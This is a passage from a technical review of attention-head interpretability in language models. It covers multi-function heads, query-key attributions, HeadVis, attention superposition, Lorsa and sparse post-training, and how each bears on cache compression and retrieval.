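Labelling a head is even harder if it does different things on different inputs. Kissane and colleagues examined this in all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's attention output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, which they call features, correspond to something recognisable, such as text about pets or the next number in a sequence.

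Each feature is made up of one slice per head, so the length of a head's slice indicates how much the head contributes to it. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features that depended most on each head:

| The ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 (10%) |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 (6%) |
| In exactly two groups | 4 (3%) |
| More varied | 118 (82%) |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The figure is 85% if we count the eight heads with minor exceptions as having one role, and it also depends on how broadly one defines a role. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 (head 10 in layer 5) track the subject of the text. Kissane and colleagues counted this head as having several roles because some of the subjects are unrelated, but one could equally call it a general context head.

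Kissane and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, since the features they did not inspect could reveal more roles. But the autoencoder could also have learned misleading features, which would make a head look more varied than it is. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses, and the researchers tested this without the autoencoder by removing the head. This hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in layer 10, so the head does seem to have both roles.

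Two heads can share an accurate label and still behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but 5.1 mostly needs at least two preceding tokens to match, while 5.5 needs only one. When Kissane and colleagues changed real examples so that only one preceding token matched, the average attention on the token to copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but remained at 0.43 in head 5.5. Mistral-7B also favours longer matches. Oskin found that, across all its heads, a token following a one-token match gets 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance, and one following a two-token match gets 3.8 times.

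Oskin's census of Mistral-7B also appears to show that nearly every head has several functions, but it is less direct evidence than the autoencoder results, which examine what heads write as well as where they attend. The census classifies one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as "diffuse", which here means that their attention is spread over several categories of token, not that it has high entropy. A head that only averaged the last 64 tokens would have one function but still count as diffuse, because its weight would be spread over all five categories of nearby tokens.

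When a model shrinks caches to save memory, a head still needs a full cache if any of its jobs requires distant text. If each job had a 10% chance of requiring it, independently of the others, a head with five jobs would have a 41% chance of needing a full cache, and a KV head serving four such heads would have an 88% chance. The real chances are unknown, but several jobs per head could help explain why safe cache budgets are much larger than the number of heads that copy a needle would suggest.

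The GPT-2 autoencoders can't show which functions need distant text, because Kissane and colleagues trained them on sequences of only 128 tokens. Still, when a head has several functions, interpretability researchers have a reason to label its individual features instead of the whole head. That reason is stronger because a single function can also be spread over several heads, an idea known as attention superposition.

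## Tracing diffuse attention or training it away

If engineers know that a head is a streaming head, they know which tokens to keep in its cache. To explain the head's role in a circuit, researchers also need to know why it attends to certain tokens and what information it passes on. For example, copy-suppression heads and induction heads can both be labeled "retrieval" heads, even though they have opposite effects on the next word.

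These questions are harder to answer when a head has several functions or spreads its attention over many tokens. Some researchers break attention down into simpler parts, while others train the model to attend to far fewer tokens.

### Why a head attends to a token

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced query-key attributions, which explain a single attention score before the softmax. They use sparse autoencoders, as Kissane and colleagues did for GPT-2, to rewrite each token's representation as a sum of features such as "first name". The query and the key are both linear functions of these representations, apart from a normalisation step, so their dot product splits into one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula:

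$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j x_i\, y_j\, s_{ij} + \text{bias terms}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here x_i is the activity of feature i at the current token, and y_j is the activity of feature j at the earlier token. The vectors q_i and k_j are what the two features add to the query and the key, so s_ij depends only on the features and the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues' version also has terms for the part of each representation that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce.

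Their simplest case is an induction task. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The team's earlier method could show that information about "Sally" reached the end of the prompt, but not why any head attended there. With query-key attributions, Kamath and colleagues found two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the "Aunt" before it, mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title before a name" feature in the key. These heads add a feature at "Sally" which records that the last token was "Aunt".
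2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Part of the score comes from a general preference for names, and part from features for the names of aunts and uncles.

This is the same two-step circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in small models, but the match depends on meaning as well as on the repeated token. To test the second step, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names instead. The researchers had to suppress the features in 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so other heads normally compensate. Gupta and colleagues found the same compensation when they masked retrieval heads.

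Several pairs of features can contribute to one attention score. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the final "Mary" attends to "Sue" partly because "Sue" followed "Mary" before, and partly because both belong to an aunt's name. If the first pair contributes 4 and the second contributes 3, "Sue" scores 7. If the text also mentions Mary Shelley, "Shelley" scores only 4, so the softmax gives "Sue" about 20 times (e³) as much weight.

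### What the head passes on

An attention score doesn't show whether the model uses what the head retrieves. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate each head's loading, which is its contribution to the link between a feature at one token and a feature at another:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s a_t \,(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s) \times \text{attention}_h$$

Here, v_s and v_t are the directions of the two features, a_s and a_t are their activities, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. Even if the head attends strongly to a token, the loading is close to zero when its matrices don't turn the first feature into anything useful. The loading can also be negative, as it should be for a copy-suppression head.

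Information can pass through one head after another, so the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 32 heads per layer, plus the option of bypassing them, there would be 33⁵ routes through five layers, or about 39 million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by computing features at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. But the explanation then also has to pass through the model's other, nonlinear layers, and it may hold only for the prompt under study.

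Different heads can attend to the same token and produce opposite results. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the colour fits, and they add a feature for plausible properties. When the question has "red" instead, "discordance heads" attend from "red" to "banana" and add a feature for statements that don't fit together. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". Wu and colleagues' test would miss both kinds of head because these heads act while the model processes the question.

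### Competition, position and unexplained features

Query-key attributions explain a token's attention score, but the softmax computes its weight from the scores of all the tokens. In a long document, the needle loses weight as competing tokens are added, which can make retrieval fail even though the needle's own score, and therefore its explanation, stays the same.

Two tokens are easy to compare because the ratio of their attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores. A researcher could subtract one token's attributions from the other's to see why a head gives the needle more weight than a similar sentence. This wouldn't explain why thousands of tokens with small weights together receive more attention than the needle. Kamath and colleagues say they can find tokens with negative contributions only by manual inspection.

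Rotary encoding is another problem because it adds positional information that the features don't contain. If a text named two aunts, the one mentioned last should probably get more attention, but the researchers left this question open. The missing positional information probably matters more for previous-token heads, which depend on the fast-turning dimensions, than for retrieval heads.

The autoencoder's errors, the part of the representation it leaves unexplained, can also hide part of the circuit. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues used attributions to show that heads attend to the right option because it has a "correct answer" feature. They could not fully trace how the model computed that feature, because the errors obscured the inputs from other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*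 (2026) proposes a way to find query-key features without training an autoencoder.

### The same heads on ordinary text

A researcher who studies a head on only one kind of prompt may describe it too narrowly. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a head's attention over a broad range of text, together with its query-key attributions, and used it to study several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

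Earlier research found a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad data, the same head also joins the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the parts of years, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three tasks, so the tasks are unlikely to be a single function.

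Even after identifying these functions, Luger and colleagues could not predict exactly when the head would use them. They tried different years in a fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not been able to see from the attention patterns or the attributions.

In text with lines of ordinary length, all three tasks need only nearby tokens. This head could probably be a streaming head, so an engineer could safely shorten its cache without knowing about any of the three tasks.

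Another head, which had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, turned out to be more general. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also attends to relevant content in dialogues and sentiment classification examples, then copies that content. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar keys. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one broad function, though they checked only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

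#### Matching without repeated tokens

HeadVis also shows heads that perform a looser form of induction. In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query has a feature for the vowel sound, and the key has one for a line break after a similar sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match "aunt" with "uncle", or a word with its translation.

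RazorAttention's test on repeated random tokens would miss a head that matches only by sound or meaning, and so would Luger and colleagues' induction score.

#### Attending to a token for what other heads put there

The most useful example for long-range retrieval is a head that tends to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

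In a text about a trip to Zambia, however, this head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had added features for Zambia at that "a" by attending from it to the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with other African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so part of the drop probably comes from changing the text at all. The fairer comparison is between 0.27 and 0.08, which still supports their explanation.

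A head can therefore get information about the charity without attending to its name. Similarly, one head could copy the content of a needle to a later token, and another could retrieve it from there. A test that measures only attention to the needle would miss the second head. If the later token were close to the question, the second head might work even with a streaming window.

Luger and colleagues chose which heads to study, so their results can't show how common this behaviour is. They also examined each pair of tokens separately, which leaves out competition between pairs. They note that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less.

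### One function spread over several heads

If several functions can share a head, one function might also need several heads, a hypothesis called attention superposition. Suppose a model needs to move information from A to X but not to Y. One head could attend to A from both X and Y, and a second could attend to A only from Y and add the same information with the opposite sign. The two contributions would cancel at Y, leaving the information only at X, though neither head performs that function alone.

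*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an artificial model in which five such functions share two heads. It also cites heads with several functions, and autoencoder features that receive contributions from several heads.

Neither of these last two observations requires superposition. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head's output has many dimensions, so it can use different directions for unrelated functions, and later layers can separate them. Several heads can also contribute to a feature because they perform the same function. Lin and colleagues found about 13 heads copying at each step in Llama-3.1-8B, and each may be easy to understand separately.

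Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested the hypothesis more directly in *Progress on Attention*. They rewrote the attention output of an 18-layer model in terms of 100,000 features, and let each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and more of the features linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

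They take this as moderate evidence for superposition and ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary. A restricted model would probably fit worse in any case. For example, if two heads did the same work, a single-head feature would capture only half of their output, and the model would need two features instead of one.

A more decisive test would be to look for heads whose function becomes clear only when researchers study them together. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that attention superposition occurs but had no confirmed example in a real language model.

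### Lorsa

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, is He and colleagues' attempt to separate functions that may share heads. They train a replacement for each attention layer that takes the same input and has to reproduce the original output. It has far more heads than the original, but each can add information in only one direction, and only the most active ones contribute at any token:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
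|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 256 | 1,024 |

The Lorsa heads include narrower versions of familiar types, such as induction heads for "you" or surnames, heads that continue number sequences, and attention sinks. In an automated test, GPT-4o had to describe each head and then predict its behaviour. By this measure, the heads were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

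In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the method reveals arithmetic heads that identify a number together, so no single head has to. For "36 + 62 =", three Lorsa heads respond to the first number: one to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads respond to the second number, one to numbers from 38 to 63, one to numbers from 55 to 99, and one to numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62.

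He and colleagues also found heads in which all later tokens attend to earlier words on one subject, such as the presidency. They suggest these heads keep the topic available and so make suitable vocabulary more likely. This could be one use of the averaging heads described earlier. But the training texts had at most 1,024 tokens, and a head's attention pattern doesn't show how much the model depends on that head.

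#### Whether the parts were spread over heads

To see where each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M came from, He and colleagues counted how many original heads they needed to account for 90% of its output:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

By this measure, about half of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, although the paper's main text gives 25%. The threshold is also strict, since a Lorsa head that gets 89% of its output from one original head counts as spread over at least two.

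Some of this spread is probably duplication. The induction head for "you" draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5, both of which were already induction heads. Two heads with overlapping functions would explain this at least as well as a hidden function visible only when the two are combined.

#### What Lorsa doesn't recover

Lorsa simplifies what heads pass on more than why they attend where they do. Each group of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads shares one set of query and key matrices, which is as large as an original head's. When He and colleagues made these matrices smaller, the replacement became much less accurate. In one test, the version with full-size matrices left about 11% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained.

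Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together through their queries and keys failed, so the method had not recovered the link between previous-token heads and induction heads, the best-known circuit in attention research. Most Lorsa heads also remained inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes low-dimensional attention outputs as a challenge for such methods, and initializes the Lorsa heads from the directions that each original head uses.

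Luger and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Copying any word is arguably one function, but a Lorsa head is limited to one direction and can't copy every word, so Lorsa splits copying into separate heads for "you", surnames and many other cases. These heads may be easier to label than the general function, but the split could come from Lorsa's design rather than the original model.

### Training attention to be sparse

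Instead of looking for simple parts in an existing model, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model so that its attention is simpler. They started from trained models and added a gate to every attention edge, meaning every pair of tokens between which a head can move information:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j g_j a_j v_j, \qquad P(g_j = 1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-q \cdot k_j)}$$

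A gate g_j is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and a closed gate removes the token's value completely. The gate has an 88% probability of being open if the dot product of the query and key is 2, and a 2% probability if it is −4.

Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token prediction loss close to a fixed target. It puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the target and less when the loss is above it. Training the sparse model to match the original's predictions also helped.

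They retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and used a less resource-intensive method that learns smaller updates for OLMo-7B. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo, so perplexity rose by roughly 2% and 4%. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo kept 0.44%.

These percentages are hard to compare because the texts had different lengths. The last row below assumes that they count only edges to the current and earlier tokens:

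| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text, in tokens | 64 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Attention edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% | about 0.4% |
| Average open edges per head at each token | 0.07 | 1.1 | 16 |

A typical head in GPT-2 therefore moves no information for most tokens. The Llama model that Draye and colleagues trained in a preliminary experiment has a similar percentage but combines 16 tokens at a time on average. If the percentage stayed at 0.4% in a text of 128,000 tokens, it would combine about 256 at a time on average.

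#### Smaller circuits

To compare circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads and edges by how much they affected the answer to a simple task, then kept the fewest needed to reproduce 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The tasks included choosing the right name in a sentence and continuing a date range with a later year. The sparse models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer edges. On a task that involved copying a letter from a repeated sequence, GPT-2's circuit shrank from 61 heads to nine, most of which had clear induction patterns.

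The reduction in heads is a stronger result than the reduction in edges. Training had already closed about 450 of every 451 edges in the sparse GPT-2, so its circuits could hardly have many. But training penalised open edges, not the number of heads in use, so it didn't guarantee that each task would depend on fewer heads.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace links between features. In GPT-2, the average link involved 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Calculating these contributions for a whole prompt took minutes instead of hours.

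#### What a closed gate leaves in place

A closed gate removes a token's value but not its effect on the other weights, because the softmax is still computed over all the tokens. In the three-token example from the start of the report, the first token has a weight of 0.67, which doesn't change when the gates for the other two close. If the third token's score then rises from 0 to 2, the first token's weight falls to 0.42, even though the third token's gate is still closed. A diagram of only the open edges therefore leaves out some of what determines the output.

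The gates also let a head output zero without an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token fell sharply after the early layers and was close to zero from layer 5 on. This fits the explanation that sinks take up the attention weight of idle heads. But if this measure counts only attention that passes through open gates, the first token could still be receiving weight in the softmax.

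### Redundant attention or a different model

The result could mean that most of the original attention was unnecessary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey Draye contributed to, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take it to suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. On this reading, training removed the noise and exposed the circuit the model was already using.

Alternatively, training may have taught the model to do the same tasks differently. Draye and colleagues favour this view and say they intended to reorganise the computation. On two tasks, the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 shared 40% to 50% of their most important heads. But the open edges in each sparse head overlapped by only 5% to 10% with the same number of top attention weights in the corresponding original head, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

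The edge comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Many of the highest weights in the original model are on the first token, where the value vector can be small, and the sparse model rarely attends there. The original model's useful edges could have survived even though the overlap is low. A fairer comparison would leave out sinks or multiply each weight by the size of the value vector. The overlap between heads is also hard to interpret without knowing how many heads each list contains. For example, two random lists of 61 heads from GPT-2's 144 would share 42% of their heads on average.

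Draye and colleagues report that forcing a trained model to keep only its highest attention weights, without retraining, breaks its performance. This is better evidence against simple redundancy, because the weaker weights must matter to the original model as a group, even if each contributes little. But after 1.2 million training steps, GPT-2 could work without nearly all of them.

So the diffuse attention seems to be replaceable, but the original model may still use it. BOSCH gave a similar result for whole heads. Models with three quarters of their heads restricted recovered most of their recall after further training. In a small experiment on two-digit addition, Draye and colleagues trained one transformer with a penalty on attention edges and one without. Both got the sums right, but they used different solutions. The ordinary one spread information across all the tokens, while the one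 trained with the penalty attended to the matching digits and then to the carry.

#### Longer texts

The main experiments trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, which are too short to show whether a model needs heads that average over thousands of tokens. Removing most of such a head's edges in a 64-token passage would reveal little about whether the model needs it on a book-length text.

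The preliminary Llama experiment, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, gives some evidence about recall:

| Accuracy | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Needle-in-a-haystack test | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Passkey test | 0.925 | 0.922 |

These results suggest that sparse training can preserve retrieval over thousands of tokens. They don't reveal much about averaging, because both tests involve retrieving one conspicuous fact. The two versions also had similar prediction losses, but the loss, like perplexity, could fail to reflect damage to a function that uses the whole document. Draye and colleagues leave contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

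### Comparison with classifying heads

| Method | The model's weights | What it can explain | Longest text in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoAttention's labels | Unchanged | Which KV heads need distant tokens | 1,048,000 tokens |
| Query-key attributions | Unchanged | Which features raise or lower one attention score | Short prompts |
| Lorsa | Unchanged, but the explanation uses a trained replacement | What small parts of an attention layer pass on | 1,024 tokens |
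| Sparse post-training | Changed | Which heads and edges the sparse model uses | 512 tokens, or 8,192 in the preliminary recall tests |

DuoAttention's labels apply to the model that the engineer will run, whereas a circuit from a sparse model explains the original only if the two work in the same way. Developers could avoid this problem by running the sparse version, but they would have to accept the small loss in performance and check for larger losses on tasks that the training didn't cover.

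Labels could also reduce the work needed to use the more detailed methods. A researcher could start with the few heads labelled as retrieval heads and use query-key attributions to compare the needle's score with the scores of similar sentences in a long document. The researcher would also have to examine earlier heads, because the features in the needle's key may come from heads that attend only to nearby words.

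Running the same copying test on the dense and sparse Llama models could show whether sparse training preserves retrieval heads. If the same heads passed in both, and masking them had the same effect, the sparse circuit would be a better guide to how the dense model retrieves. If different heads passed, the nearly identical needle scores would come from different mechanisms.
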